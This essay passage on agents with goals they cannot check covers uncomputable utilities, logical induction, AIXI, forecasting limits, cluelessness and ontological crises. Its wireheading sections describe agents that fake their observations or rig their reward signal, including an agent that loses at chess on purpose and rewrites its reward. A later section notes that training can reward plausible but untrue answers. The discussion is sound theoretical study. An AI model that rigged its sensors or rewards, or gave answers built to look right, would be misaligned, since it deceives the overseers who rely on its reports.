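A bigger obstacle to establishing BB(6) than its size is that someone must first settle whether a six-state machine nicknamed Antihydra ever stops. Antihydra in effect starts with the number 8 and keeps multiplying by one and a half, rounding down, which gives 8, 12, 18, 27, 40, 60, 90, 135 and so on. It stops if there are ever more than twice as many odd numbers as even ones so far. If odd and even numbers turn up about as randomly as heads and tails, it is extremely unlikely ever to stop, and the longer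 it runs, the less likely this becomes. A sensible agent would therefore be very confident that Antihydra runs forever, but it couldn't check, because nobody knows how to prove it.

Any fixed set of consistent axioms can prove the values of BB only up to some number of states. Mathematicians usually work within the axioms of set theory known as ZFC. By 2023 Stefan O'Rear and Johannes Riebel had designed a machine with 745 states that searches through the consequences of ZFC and stops if it finds a contradiction, and others have since found smaller ones. If ZFC is consistent, this machine never stops. But Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that a consistent system of this kind can't prove its own consistency, so ZFC can't prove that the machine never stops. It can't prove the value of BB(745) either. If it could, it could also prove that the machine is still running after BB(745) steps and therefore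 runs forever.

A more capable agent could settle this machine by adding a new axiom, for example that ZFC is consistent. The same argument then applies to the enlarged set of axioms, perhaps with a bigger machine. The agent can keep adding axioms, but it has to trust each one without a proof from the earlier ones, and no set of axioms that a program can list will settle every machine.

### Can an agent do without a computable utility function?

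Perhaps an agent doesn't need to evaluate its goal. In *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, Abram Demski (2020) argues against a view he calls reductive utility. On this view, a rational agent has a utility function over complete descriptions of the world, and some program can compute the function's value to any desired precision.

His main example is a button that the agent can press on any day. Pressing it is worth 10, whatever the day, and never pressing it is worth −10. A program can compute the utility of a history by searching for the press, but if there is no press, it will search forever. No program can avoid this problem, because to compute the utility to within, say, 1, it has to stop after reading finitely many days, so two histories that agree for long enough must get nearly the same answer. If the agent first presses the button on day one trillion, the history before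 that day is the same as if it never pressed, but the utilities differ by 20. Mathematicians call such a utility function discontinuous.

Demski proposes to start from what the agent can think about instead of from complete worlds. He borrows a framework from Richard Jeffrey and Ethan Bolker, in which the agent assigns a probability P and a value V directly to events such as "I press the button this week". The values have to fit together. If A and B can't both happen, then

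V(A or B) = [P(A)V(A) + P(B)V(B)] / [P(A) + P(B)].

The agent only has to update these numbers. Suppose it starts with a probability of 1/4 that it will press the button on the first day, 1/8 on the second, 1/16 on the third and so on, which leaves a probability of 1/2 that it never will. After n days without a press, the probability that it will ever press is 1/(1 + 2ⁿ). The value of its situation is 0 at the start, about −7.8 after three days and about −9.98 after ten. These calculations need only simple arithmetic, although no program can compute the utility of every history. Demski remarks that such an agent would press the button immediately.

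Coherent expectations don't guarantee that an agent has a best option, though. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, describe a button that gives a utility of 1 − 1/t if the agent first presses it on day t. Pressing on day 100 gives 0.99 and pressing on day 1,000 gives 0.999, so waiting one more day is always better. An agent can get as close to 1 as it likes by choosing a late enough day. But as its plans improve, they look more and more like never pressing, which gives 0. Wyeth and Hutter show that some policy is always optimal if the utility function is continuous.

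### A button controlled by a random program

Demski no longer requires the agent to compute the utility of every world, only the expected utility given each event that matters to its decisions. Vanessa Kosoy, who also works on the mathematical theory of agents, asks in a review of Demski's essay how often an agent could compute those expected utilities but not the utility of every world.

Her counterexample changes only who presses the button. At the beginning of time, somebody picks a program at random by tossing a coin for each bit, in a language where no complete program is the beginning of another. The button goes down on day n if the program stops after n steps. Nothing about this process is mysterious, and anyone with a coin and a computer could simulate it day by day. The probability that the button ever goes down is the probability that a random program stops,

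Ω = the sum of 2^(−length of p) over all programs p that stop,

which is Chaitin's constant, after the mathematician Gregory Chaitin. With Demski's payoffs, the button is worth 20Ω − 10.

No program can compute Ω to any requested precision, because Ω's digits contain the answers to the halting problem. Suppose someone knew the first n binary digits. She could run all programs in parallel and add up the probabilities of those that stop until the total reached the number those digits give. If another program of n bits or fewer stopped after that, it would add at least 2⁻ⁿ and push the total above Ω, which is impossible. So she would know that all programs up to that length that were still running would never stop.

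Ω is limit-computable, however, because that running total climbs towards it. Suppose the agent has to choose between this button and a sure payment worth 3. The button is the better choice if Ω is greater than 0.65. In that case, the total will eventually pass 0.65 and the agent will know. Otherwise, the total will stay below 0.65 forever, and the agent can't tell from the total alone whether it has waited long enough.

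The example shows that an agent can need an uncomputable number even when its beliefs about what happens each day are computable. It doesn't show that agents often meet such buttons. Kosoy herself doubts that theorists need uncomputable utility functions at all, and would rather they first understood the computable case thoroughly. In a later comment, Demski concedes that he set up a false dichotomy for illustration, since a theorist could believe in utility functions over worlds without requiring them to be computable. He maintains that uncomputable ones look much less strange if the theorist starts from expectations about events.

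### What logical induction guarantees

Demski's preferred framework doesn't require the agent to know numbers like Ω exactly. It uses logical induction, a way of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) explains it as a stock market. Each statement has a share that is worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, and the share's price on a given day is the probability assigned to the statement that day. Meanwhile, a slow process proves theorems one after another from fixed axioms.

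The prices form a logical inductor if no trader can make unlimited profits from them while risking only a limited amount. This applies to every trader whose strategy for day n can be computed in time polynomial in n. For example, if the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stayed at 50 cents, a trader could buy one share a day and gain 50 cents on each once the proof appeared. Garrabrant and colleagues give an algorithm that produces prices no such trader can exploit.

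The price of every statement therefore converges. If a price kept swinging between 40 and 60 cents, a trader could buy low and sell high forever. Prices go to $1 for statements the axioms prove and to $0 for statements they refute.

Other statements are undecidable, meaning the axioms neither prove nor refute them. The price of an undecidable statement ends up strictly between 0 and 1. It can't fall to 0, because the possible profits of a trader who starts with $1 would then grow without limit. She would spend 50 cents on one share when the price drops below 50 cents, 25 cents on another when it drops below 25 cents, and so on, never spending more than her dollar. Since nobody ever refutes the statement, every share might still turn out to be worth $1.

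Garrabrant and colleagues apply this to the halting problem. If an efficient method generates programs that all stop, a logical inductor learns to give each new one a high probability of stopping, often long before there would be time to run it. If they all provably never stop, it learns to give each new one a low probability of stopping. If a machine never stops but the axioms can't prove it, the inductor's probability that the machine ever stops stays above 0. But its probability on day n that the machine stops within f(n) steps goes to 0 for any computable f, however fast f grows.

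The simple procedure of Putnam and Gold does better on machines of this last kind because it starts with the right answer and keeps it, though it is wrong about every machine that does stop until that machine stops. The logical inductor never fully reaches the right answer on these machines, because it has to give some probability to every world that is consistent with the axioms. These include worlds where the machine stops after a "nonstandard" number of steps, larger than any ordinary number. If the inductor estimated the value of Kosoy's button, it would settle on a probability above Ω, because it would give a little weight to programs that never stop.

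Logical induction guarantees that the probabilities of undecidable statements will be coherent with one another, which is weaker than guaranteeing that they approach the truth. It also sets no useful limit on how long this takes. A logical inductor would still meet the definition if someone set all its probabilities to 0 on the 23rd day, because the definition concerns only the long run. Garrabrant and colleagues call their account theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical, and point out that their algorithm doesn't make decisions.

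Demski accepts the awkward consequence that an agent that does make decisions on this basis may put off an action forever. With his original button, any doubt about pressing it later is a reason to press it now. But if waiting brings some real benefit, the agent may put off pressing the button every day, each time expecting to press it eventually. Logic would not expose the mistake, since "I will press the button someday" stays consistent with everything the agent can prove. By the theorem about machines that never stop, the agent would even come to doubt that it will press the button within any number of days it can compute, yet still give some probability to pressing it someday. Demski counts this as an alignment problem if people built the agent, and says he does not yet know how they could give it feedback that prevents the mistake.

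This is the worst possible outcome for the agent's actual goal. The agent gets −10 even though it has coherent beliefs, unlimited time and a button it can press. Its proxy, the expected value of its situation, may still look good every day.

### Preferences that a computer can list

In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved a forerunner of Savage's result for gambles with known odds. If an agent's preferences obey their axioms, there is a utility function u such that the agent always prefers the gamble with the higher expected value of u. The axioms require that the agent can rank any two gambles, that its rankings are transitive, that mixing the same third gamble into two others doesn't reverse their order, and that no gamble is infinitely better or worse than another. The theorem doesn't in general provide a way to compute u.

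Lopez-Wild's *A Computable von Neumann-Morgenstern Representation Theorem* shows that a wide class of agents have a computable utility function u. Besides the usual axioms, the theorem assumes, roughly, that the agent's preferences are continuous and that for any simple gamble a program can list everything the agent strictly prefers to it and everything the agent likes strictly less.

Gambles can serve as a scale for measuring utility. We set the utility of a bad gamble R at 0 and that of a good gamble S at 1. To measure an outcome x between them, we compare it with mixtures that give S with probability q and R otherwise. If the agent prefers x to the mixture with q = 0.6 but likes it less than the one with q = 0.7, the utility of x is between 0.6 and 0.7. As the program lists more comparisons, this interval becomes as narrow as we want.

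Lopez-Wild also proves a partial converse. If u is computable and the space of outcomes is "computably compact", then the preferences that come from maximizing u's expected value are computable too. A space is computably compact if, given any endless list of regions that together cover it, a program can find a finite part of the list that already covers it. He leaves open whether the converse holds without this condition.

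By the main theorem, if no computable function represents an agent's preferences, then either the agent breaks one of the axioms or no program can list its preferences in the required way. An agent that runs on a computer therefore can't have both an uncomputable utility function in von Neumann and Morgenstern's sense and preferences that a program can list in this way. For example, the preferences in Demski's button case fail the continuity condition. As the day of the press moves further into the future, the history approaches one without a press, but its value stays at 10.

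This doesn't refute Demski, whose agent only needs values for events it can describe, not a ranking of gambles over complete infinite histories. But the theorem narrows what it could mean for such an agent to have an uncomputable goal. Lopez-Wild thinks that humans, other animals and today's algorithms are most likely computable agents. If so, nobody could infer an uncomputable goal from the gambles they would choose. The goal would have to be evident in something else, such as when they revise their proxies.

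### How uncomputable is the ideal agent?

An agent with an easily checked goal can run into the same barrier. AIXI is a mathematical model of an ideal agent, which Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000. Its only goal is a large total of rewards, which are numbers it receives with its observations (later ones usually count for less). It can score its past by adding up the rewards it has received. To predict its future, it considers every environment that a program could generate, in a broad sense that includes environments that may end. It gives more weight to the simpler ones and chooses the action with the highest expected total.

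Leike and Hutter prove that no program can do what AIXI does. If one could, another program could generate an environment that gives no reward as long as the agent acts as AIXI would, and a reward of 1 at every step after the agent first deviates. This environment would be among those AIXI considers from the start. Over time AIXI would learn to predict that its usual behaviour brings no reward, but the chance that it was in this environment would keep the expected reward for deviating above some fixed positive amount. AIXI would therefore eventually deviate from what AIXI does, which is a contradiction.

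In its original form, with no end to its planning, AIXI isn't even limit-computable, at least for some choices of the programming language used to define simplicity. No program could produce guesses at its next action that always settled on the right one. Leike and Hutter trace this to two causes:

- Two actions may be exactly equally good. If one is better, a program can find this out by estimating both values more and more closely. If they are equal, the estimates get closer forever and the program never learns that there is a tie.
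- The original definition counts rewards only in futures that go on forever. Suppose one action pays 1 and then the world ends, while another pays a tiny amount and the world continues without further rewards. AIXI takes the tiny amount.

Both problems have a remedy. The agent can accept any action whose value is within some small ε of the best, so it no longer has to detect ties, and it can count all the rewards it receives, whether or not the environment continues. These changes make AIXI limit-computable. If the agent also knew which environment it was in, and that environment was sure never to end, a program could compute a policy within ε of the best. The agent's goal would still be to add up rewards, so the modified agent is uncomputable because it is uncertain about its environment.

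Leike and Hutter argue that any ideal for a perfect agent should be limit-computable, because otherwise no ordinary computer could approach it and it would be useless as a guide for practical research. But a limit-computable ideal may not help much when the agent has to act. The agent's guesses at the best action eventually come within ε of optimal, but it can't tell whether its current guess is that close. Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), describes another limit-computable agent, which explores more than AIXI does. Averaged over time, its performance approaches the best possible in every environment it considers.

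The learning part of AIXI is less of a problem than the planning part. It resembles Solomonoff induction, an idealized way of predicting a sequence by weighing all the programs that might be producing it. Leike and Hutter (2015) point out in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* that Solomonoff induction converges to the correct beliefs whenever the data come from a computable source. Its predictions are uncomputable, but the standard version is limit-computable.

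Wyeth and Hutter extend AIXI from rewards to any continuous utility function over complete histories. Suppose a program can approximate the utility from below, and the agent assumes the worst wherever its hypotheses stop making predictions. Then a program can also approximate the value of the best policy from below. This result doesn't cover Demski's button or the monk's bell because both goals are discontinuous. The monk's goal is discontinuous because he can still get everything he wanted or nothing, however long the bell has been ringing.

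## Do better world models reveal what an agent cannot observe?

People often work out what they cannot observe. In 1835 the philosopher Auguste Comte gave the chemical composition of the stars as an example of something nobody would ever find out. About 25 years later, Gustav Kirchhoff and Robert Bunsen showed that each element produces its own pattern of lines in a spectrum, and astronomers have used starlight to work out the composition of stars ever since. They still can't take a sample of a star, but they have a better model of how starlight arises. If an agent can't check a goal only because it can't observe the relevant facts, a better world model might let it infer them in the same way.

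### Caring about the world instead of the sensors

A better model helps only if the agent's goal concerns the world and not its sensor readings. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau explore the other case by imagining a delusion box, a program between the world and the agent's sensors. The agent writes this program itself and can use it to replace any reading with another.

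An agent that wants a high reward signal, which ranges from 0 to 1, can set the box to show 1 forever. If it thinks the box exists with probability P and expects an average reward of r without using it, then using the box is worth at least P per step. Leaving it alone is worth at most Pr + (1 − P). The box is the better choice once P is greater than 1/(2 − r), which is two-thirds if r is 0.5. Ring and Orseau argue that an agent will fake its observations if it recognizes success by them, and will make them monotonous if it wants to predict them. Only an agent that wants to learn about its environment has a reason not to rely on the box, since it learns nothing from faked readings.

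In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Bill Hibbard's remedy is to compute utility from the agent's learned model. He gives the example of his dogs, which are out of sight. He is confident that they are in the kitchen, and since he can't hear them, he thinks they are resting and reasonably happy. Because he cares about them, he has a reason to avoid anything that would make his picture of them less accurate.

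Hibbard also works through a toy case with three switches. The agent sees two of them and scores a point whenever its guess matches the third. The hidden switch always copies what one of the visible switches showed a moment earlier, so an agent that has learned this rule can work out the hidden switch's state without observing it. One time in a hundred, a visible switch breaks its usual pattern at random, so the agent has to keep looking. It could use a delusion box to make the visible switches show anything, but this would make its guesses worse, and Hibbard proves that it leaves the box alone. He adds that in a world with no randomness, an agent with a complete model would have no reason to keep looking.

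Hibbard's argument works only if the utility function ignores the state of the agent's sensors. Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the sensors are part of the world. A utility function over states of the world can therefore reward states in which the sensors are rigged, and then the agent will rig them.

Everitt and Hutter also describe an agent that has to learn what its goal is. It thinks there is a two-thirds chance that it should avoid losing at chess and a one-third chance that it should lose. If it loses on purpose and rigs its reward signal to read 1, its evidence fits only the second possibility, so it concludes that losing was the goal all along and gives itself a perfect score. Their solution is to allow only actions that leave the agent's beliefs about its goal unchanged on average. (Whether a capable agent would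 want to use what it learns about its goal is a separate question.)

### Rival explanations of the same data

A model-based agent can still have the wrong model. Hibbard's *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, a short summary of his proposal, gives the example of someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer and shoots himself trying to dry his hair. More data usually corrects such mistakes, because pistols and hair dryers behave differently. But more data can't distinguish between two hypotheses that predict exactly the same observations.

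Suppose a charity pays for a clinic abroad and knows it only from written reports. Let R be the hypothesis that the clinic is real, F the hypothesis that a forger is making it up, and D all the reports so far. Bayes' rule says that

P(R|D) / P(F|D) = [P(D|R) / P(D|F)] × [P(R) / P(F)].

The last factor is the odds before any reports arrived. The factor before it compares how probable the reports are under the two hypotheses. If the forger sends the same reports a real clinic would, equally often, that factor is always 1. A charity that starts with odds of nine to one in favour of a real clinic still has those odds after a million reports. If the forger instead makes a visible slip in one report out of a hundred, each clean report multiplies the odds by 1/0.99, and a thousand clean reports multiply them by about 23,000.

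A more capable agent can look for an observation that would distinguish the hypotheses, for example by sending an inspector. But some competing hypotheses predict the same observations in every case. In 1921, Bertrand Russell gave the example of a world that came into existence five minutes ago, with all our memories and records already in place. If someone wants to have kept last year's promises, whether they met that goal depends on whether this hypothesis is true.

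In such cases the agent's choice of model depends on its prior. Hibbard's agent picks the program q that maximizes P(h|q)ρ(q), where h is its history and the prior ρ(q) halves with every extra bit of program. When two programs predict the history equally well, the agent picks the shorter one. This is probably a good rule, and it seems to count against the hypothesis that the world is five minutes old, because a program that starts with everybody's memories in place has to list them. But which of two programs is shorter can depend on the programming language, and the agent cannot learn from observation that shorter programs are more likely to be true when longer ones predict the same things.

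Solomonoff induction converges to correct beliefs about what the agent will observe, but this doesn't reveal what the agent cannot observe. Two programs can output the same observations forever while describing entirely different causes of them. Such convergence results also usually assume that the true hypothesis is among those the agent considers. *Embedded Agency* notes that this assumption fails for an agent smaller than its world, so a number of the guarantees no longer hold.

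### How far ahead can an agent forecast?

An agent cannot observe some facts because they lie in the future. If it knew the laws of nature and the exact present state of the world, it might be able to calculate them, but no measurement is exact. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz (1975) explained in a talk on the atmosphere that if observations can't determine which of several present states is the true one, there is no basis for saying which future will follow.

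In a chaotic system, the differences between those states grow exponentially. If the agent's measurement is off by ε₀, its forecast after time t is off by about ε₀e^(λt), where λ is a number called the Lyapunov exponent. The forecast stays useful until its error reaches the largest the agent can tolerate, Δ, which happens at

t ≈ (1/λ) ln(Δ/ε₀).

The error doubles every (ln 2)/λ, so measuring a thousand times more precisely extends the forecast by (ln 1,000)/λ, or about ten doubling times. Similarly, in the hiker's knapsack problem, a thousand times more computing allowed about ten more items.

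*Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) tests how errors grow in GraphCast, a weather model that Google DeepMind trained on past weather. When two forecasts started from almost identical conditions, the difference between them doubled about once a day after the first few days. At that rate, measuring the starting conditions a thousand times more accurately would extend forecasts by ten days, and extending them by a year would require measurements about 10¹¹⁰ times more accurate. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the effective computing power available for AI is growing about tenfold a year. Even on the generous assumption that measurement errors shrank just as fast, forecasts would reach only about 3.3 days further each year.

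Under the formula, a forecast can reach any date if the measurements are precise enough. Lorenz (1969), in *The predictability of a flow which possesses many scales of motion*, proposed that this isn't true of some fluids. Errors in small eddies double faster than errors in large weather systems, and they spread to the larger scales. Hossenfelder (2020), in *The Real Butterfly Effect*, illustrates this with a grid of weather stations that allows a five-day forecast. A finer grid adds two and a half days, a still finer one adds one and a quarter, and so on, so the total never passes ten days. Such a system follows exact laws, but an observer can't distinguish it from one that is partly random.

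Nobody has shown that the atmosphere is such a system. *A generalization of Lorenz's model for the predictability of flows* notes that meteorologists accept Lorenz's theory more widely than the model he based it on. Palmer, Döring and Seregin (2014) wrote in *The real butterfly effect* that it was still an open question whether the standard equations of fluid motion have this property. They found evidence for it in simulations and operational forecasts, but only some of the time. Forecasters can tell in advance when it is likely by running many slightly different forecasts and seeing how fast they diverge. An agent can therefore at least learn how far to trust its predictions. Durran and Gingrich (2014) add that large-scale errors, which better measurement can reduce, may often be what limits forecasts.

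Machine-learning models allow new tests of the limit. Vonich and Hakim ran GraphCast forecasts from 732 starting times, two on each day of 2020, and adjusted the starting conditions of each to match the weather that followed as closely as they could. After ten days, the average error was 86 per cent lower than without the adjustments. In a smaller set of longer runs, the adjusted forecasts stayed useful for 27.5 days and measurably better than the unadjusted ones for 33 days. The adjustments were about as large as ordinary measurement errors. Vonich and Hakim conclude that some starting conditions allow forecasts far beyond two weeks, and suggest that small-scale errors may affect the large scales only weakly.

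An agent could not have made these forecasts at the time, because finding the adjustments required knowing the later weather. The adjustments also didn't follow a pattern that it could have reused, since adding their average to every forecast cut the error by only 1 or 2 per cent. Some of the adjustments corrected faults in GraphCast instead of errors in the data. When Vonich and Hakim fed the adjusted conditions into another model, Pangu-Weather, the error fell by 21 per cent at four days, compared with 62 per cent in GraphCast.

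GraphCast's long forecasting range also has a less hopeful explanation. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* that small errors don't grow rapidly in such models because the training data omit the small, fast motions where that growth starts. They trained networks on a simplified atmosphere with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones. When trained only on the slow variables, sampled at long intervals, the networks forecast those variables well but showed no butterfly effect. Training on the full data reproduced the rapid error growth, but forecasts of the slow variables were about seven times worse.

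Pangu-Weather showed a similar trade-off. The version that moves forward 24 hours at a time gave useful forecasts for 9.3 days, and the version that moves one hour at a time did so for 2.0 days. The one-hour version also takes 24 times as many steps, each of which can add an error, so this result alone doesn't establish the cause. But in the simplified atmosphere, networks given only the slow variables mostly kept their slow error growth even at the shortest time step.

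So a more faithful world model can be a worse forecaster. The models that best predict next week's weather seem to learn the average effect of small motions without tracking them. The month-long forecasts may also partly reflect how smooth GraphCast is. They can't be purely an artefact, because Vonich and Hakim compared them with real weather. But a forecaster would have to find such starting conditions in advance to show how much of the gain is usable.

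The past can be harder to reconstruct than the future is to predict. Hassanzadeh and colleagues trained a network to run the weather backwards and found that it stayed useful for 6.5 days, compared with 9.1 days for the forward version. Friction and mixing erase the differences between earlier states, so a tiny error in the estimate of the present can correspond to a huge error in the estimate of the past. An agent whose goal depends on what happened long ago, and which has no records, can't simply calculate it from the present.

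But many goals don't require predicting particular events. We can forecast that July in Paris will be warmer than January even though weather is chaotic. An agent also needs less foresight if it can keep intervening, as a thermostat does when it holds a room at 20 degrees without a weather forecast.

### Places that can never report back

Cosmologists think that the expansion of the universe is accelerating. If it continues as the standard model predicts, light leaving today from a galaxy more than about 16 or 17 billion light-years away will never reach us. An agent here can neither observe nor affect what happens there from now on. It can only extrapolate, for example by assuming that those regions resemble the ones it can see.

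For many goals, what lies beyond the horizon makes no difference to what the agent should do. If it wants as many happy lives as possible, the lives beyond the horizon add the same unknown number whatever it chooses. But if it wants at least one civilization to survive somewhere, its best choice depends on whether there are others beyond the horizon, which no instrument will ever detect. If there are, it can reasonably take more risks with its own. This is another reason goals that split into separate parts are easier to pursue.

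An agent can also act in places from which it can never learn the result. A probe travelling at nearly the speed of light could reach galaxies almost as far away as the horizon, but a report from more than about half that distance would never get back. An agent that sent probes to found happy colonies that far away would have only one chance to choose their design, and becoming more capable later would not let it learn how the colonies turned out.

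### Cluelessness about distant consequences

Philosophers have raised a similar problem about ordinary actions. In *Consequentialism and Cluelessness* (2000), James Lenman argues against consequentialism, the view that the rightness of an action depends on its consequences. He imagines a bandit in ancient Germany who spares a woman whose descendants include Hitler, born some two thousand years later. Small actions can have such effects too, because delaying a couple by a minute can change which child they conceive, and that child's descendants will go on changing who meets whom. We can therefore foresee only a tiny part of an action's consequences.

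If Lenman means that we don't know the actual consequences, this argument would still apply to a far better forecaster, because tracing who will exist in two thousand years would require following billions of chaotic interactions. The argument doesn't depend on butterflies causing storms. A letter in Physics Today's *Butterfly effects* argues that they can't, because friction between molecules absorbs so small a disturbance.

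The usual reply is that the agent doesn't need to trace an action's unknown effects. It has no reason to think that sparing the woman makes a future tyrant more likely than killing her does, so the unknown effects cancel out in its expectations and it can choose based on the foreseeable ones. Lenman doubts that this is a legitimate use of probability. If he is wrong, even a modest forecaster can choose well in expectation, and almost as well as a brilliant one.

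Hilary Greaves, in *Cluelessness* (2016), accepts something like this reply for simple cases but thinks others are harder. Suppose someone donates to a charity that distributes mosquito nets. The nets save children's lives, which affects the size of the population, and that may help or harm people for centuries. The donor has specific reasons to expect large effects in both directions, and no obvious way to weigh them. Greaves calls this complex cluelessness.

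Suppose the nets do 1 unit of good in the near future, while reasonable estimates of their later effects range from −10 to +10. A donor can't say whether donating is good overall. If better models narrow the range to between −0.5 and +0.5, she can. A better forecaster would therefore escape some complex cluelessness, as long as evidence exists to narrow the range. But many models of society fit the past about equally well, so their likelihoods are nearly equal, and yet they diverge over the next thousand years. The donor's answer then depends on her prior again, until enough of those years have passed to tell the models apart.

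Current AI systems forecast quite well over short periods. ForecastBench, a regular test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, scores forecasters by the average squared difference between the probability they gave and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50 per cent scores 0.25. In October 2025 the institute reported adjusted scores of 0.101 for the best AI model and 0.081 for superforecasters, people with an exceptional record in forecasting tournaments. Based on the trend, it expected AI models to catch up around November 2026. But the test can only score questions that have already resolved, so it would take at least a thousand years to establish a track record on thousand-year forecasts.

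In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, the philosopher Christian Tarsney asks how quickly our influence on the future fades. In his model, someone tries to put the world into a lasting state, such as one in which humanity survives. Each year there is a chance r of an event that makes the attempt irrelevant, such as a later disaster that destroys humanity anyway. If the benefit is the same every year, its expected total is proportional to 1/r, so it is about 100 years' worth when r is 1 per cent and about a million years' worth when r is one in a million. If the benefit instead grows with the cube of time, because people settle more of space, the total is proportional to 1/r⁴, so halving r multiplies it by 16. Tarsney concludes that the far future can still dominate the expected-value calculation, though perhaps only because of small probabilities of enormous benefits.

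Better forecasting can give an agent a more accurate estimate of r, but if r is high, the agent only learns that its influence will soon disappear. It gains more if it can foresee the particular events and either choose actions whose effects survive them or prevent them. That takes power over the world as well as knowledge of it, and the agent would have to keep that power for as long as it wants its influence to last.

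### Questions with no agreed test

A model may contain an answer that nobody can extract from it. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, discusses this in *Inaccessible information* (2020). Suppose people train a model to predict what Alice will say. They can check its predictions against her words, and the model may need to represent her thoughts to predict well. But they can't check its answers about what she is thinking. Training rewards answers that look right to them, so a model that gives plausible answers does as well in training as one whose answers match its internal representation of her thoughts.

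When an agent has a goal it cannot check, the part of it that evaluates the goal must be able to read the relevant facts. It is not enough for another part of the agent, or a machine it consults, to model them. Interactive proofs solved a similar problem for mathematical claims by ending the questioning with a calculation that the weak checker could do itself. Nobody knows an equivalent last step for claims about Alice's thoughts. Better tools for examining the model's workings might supply one, if researchers could test those tools on cases with known answers.

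With consciousness and moral value, it isn't even clear what would count as reading the facts correctly. Two theories could agree about everything an octopus does and everything that happens in its nerves, but disagree about whether it feels pain. By Bayes' rule, no observation of octopuses could then change the odds between them. An agent that wants to prevent suffering might become able to predict every movement of every octopus and still not know whether any of them suffer.

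Philosophical argument might settle questions that observation can't, but Wei Dai, who writes about philosophical problems in AI alignment, is cautious about this in *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* (2019). He suggests that philosophy may be like an endless debate, in which someone can always add another argument or counterargument and nobody knows how to stop early and be sure of the answer. If he is right, a better reasoner's opinions might settle on the truth without any sign that they had, as successive estimates of a limit-computable quantity can.

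The hopeful reply is that better reasoners have settled questions like this before. People argued for centuries about whether some infinities are larger than others, or what it means to follow a mechanical procedure, until Georg Cantor and Alan Turing gave answers that nearly everyone who studies these subjects now accepts. A much better reasoner might find an equally compelling theory of consciousness. It might also find that the question has no answer, so people could stop looking for one.

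These precedents are encouraging, but Cantor and Turing gave definitions that people could test on cases they already understood, and proved theorems from those definitions. People's intuitions about which animals feel pain conflict much more, and might still conflict after the best possible argument. It is reasonable to expect a more capable agent to answer some of these questions, but less capable agents may be unable to tell when it has.

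### When a better model removes the terms of the goal

An agent that adopts a better model can also stop understanding a goal it used to understand. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) imagines an agent that learned classical physics and wants to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. Then it learns quantum physics, in which atoms aren't clearly defined objects and may not appear in the basic description of the world. Its predictions improve, but its utility function now refers to things that its model no longer contains. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis, where an ontology is the set of things and states an agent uses to describe the world.

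De Blanc's solution is to translate states of the new model into states of the old one, where the old utility function U assigns each state a number. He looks for a function φ that maps each new state to a probability distribution over old states, so the agent can evaluate a new state by taking the expected value of U over that distribution. To find φ, he also looks for a translation in the other direction, and adjusts both so that the two models' predictions match as closely as possible. Translating a state, predicting the result of an action in the other model and translating back should give nearly the same prediction as staying in the original model. The models' predictions of what the agent's sensors will show should also match.

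He tried this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four positions and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can see when it is at either end, but the positions in between look alike. Then it discovers the corridor has five positions. In the best of ten runs, the program matched the new ends with the old ends, the new second position with the old second, and the new fourth with the old third. It split the new middle position about evenly between the old second and third. The agent still wants to stand at the right-hand end, as most people would expect.

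The corridor is an easy case, because the right-hand end looks the same to the agent's sensors in both models. De Blanc describes his method as ad hoc, and it takes too much computation for large models. It also returns the closest translation even when nothing in the new model is close. Hibbard's agents face this difficulty from the start, because their designers have to describe what matters before the agent has learned its model. If the description matches nothing in the model, the agent fails or keeps looking. Demski's proposal to value events without first defining complete worlds doesn't remove the problem, because the agent still has to decide which events in its new model are the ones it valued in the old one.

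Physicists kept the word "temperature" when they adopted quantum physics, and had good reasons for the new definition. But someone who wants to bring peace to the ghosts in an old house, and then learns that there are no ghosts, has several options. She might comfort the living people who fear them, preserve the memory of the dead, or conclude that there is nothing left to do. Her new model may predict the results of each option very accurately, but it doesn't determine which one she wanted, because she formed that wish in terms of a world she no longer believes in.

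## Does pursuing a proxy harder bring the goal closer?

As an agent becomes more capable, its proxy usually gets more accurate, because the agent can calculate more and better infer what it cannot see. But the agent also gets better at finding options that score well, including those that score well only because the proxy is wrong. Whether it ends up closer to its goal depends on how fast the proxy's errors shrink compared with how fast the agent's search grows, and on how large the rare errors are.

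### Choosing from more options

Suppose a foundation wants to fund the research project that will do the most good, and a reviewer scores every proposal. Let V be a proposal's true value and X the reviewer's error, so the score is P = V + X. Suppose V and X are independent and both follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The foundation funds the proposal with the highest score.

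Let m be the average value of the best of n proposals, which is 1.54 for 10 proposals and 3.24 for 1,000. The foundation would average m if it could see V, but it can only see P. Scores have a standard deviation of √2, so the winning score averages m√2. Since value and error vary equally, on average half of any score is value, and the winner's expected value is m/√2. If the error has a standard deviation of σ instead of 1, the winner's expected value is m/√(1 + σ²).

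| Proposals | Standard deviation of the error | Winner's expected value | Best available | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 1.09 | 1.54 | 0.45 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 2.29 | 3.24 | 0.95 |
| 1,000 | 0.5 | 2.90 | 3.24 | 0.34 |

Looking at 1,000 proposals instead of 10 more than doubles the true value the foundation gets, but it also doubles the shortfall. The larger search therefore helps a foundation that wants a good project but leaves one that wants the best project further from it. The winner is still worth 71 per cent of the best available. Halving the error more than offsets the increase in the shortfall.

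With errors like these, accuracy doesn't have to improve much to keep the shortfall from growing as the search expands. If the foundation looked at a million proposals instead of a thousand, the best would be worth about 4.86. To keep the shortfall at 0.95, the error's standard deviation would have to fall by about a quarter, from 1 to about 0.74.

### When rare errors are enormous

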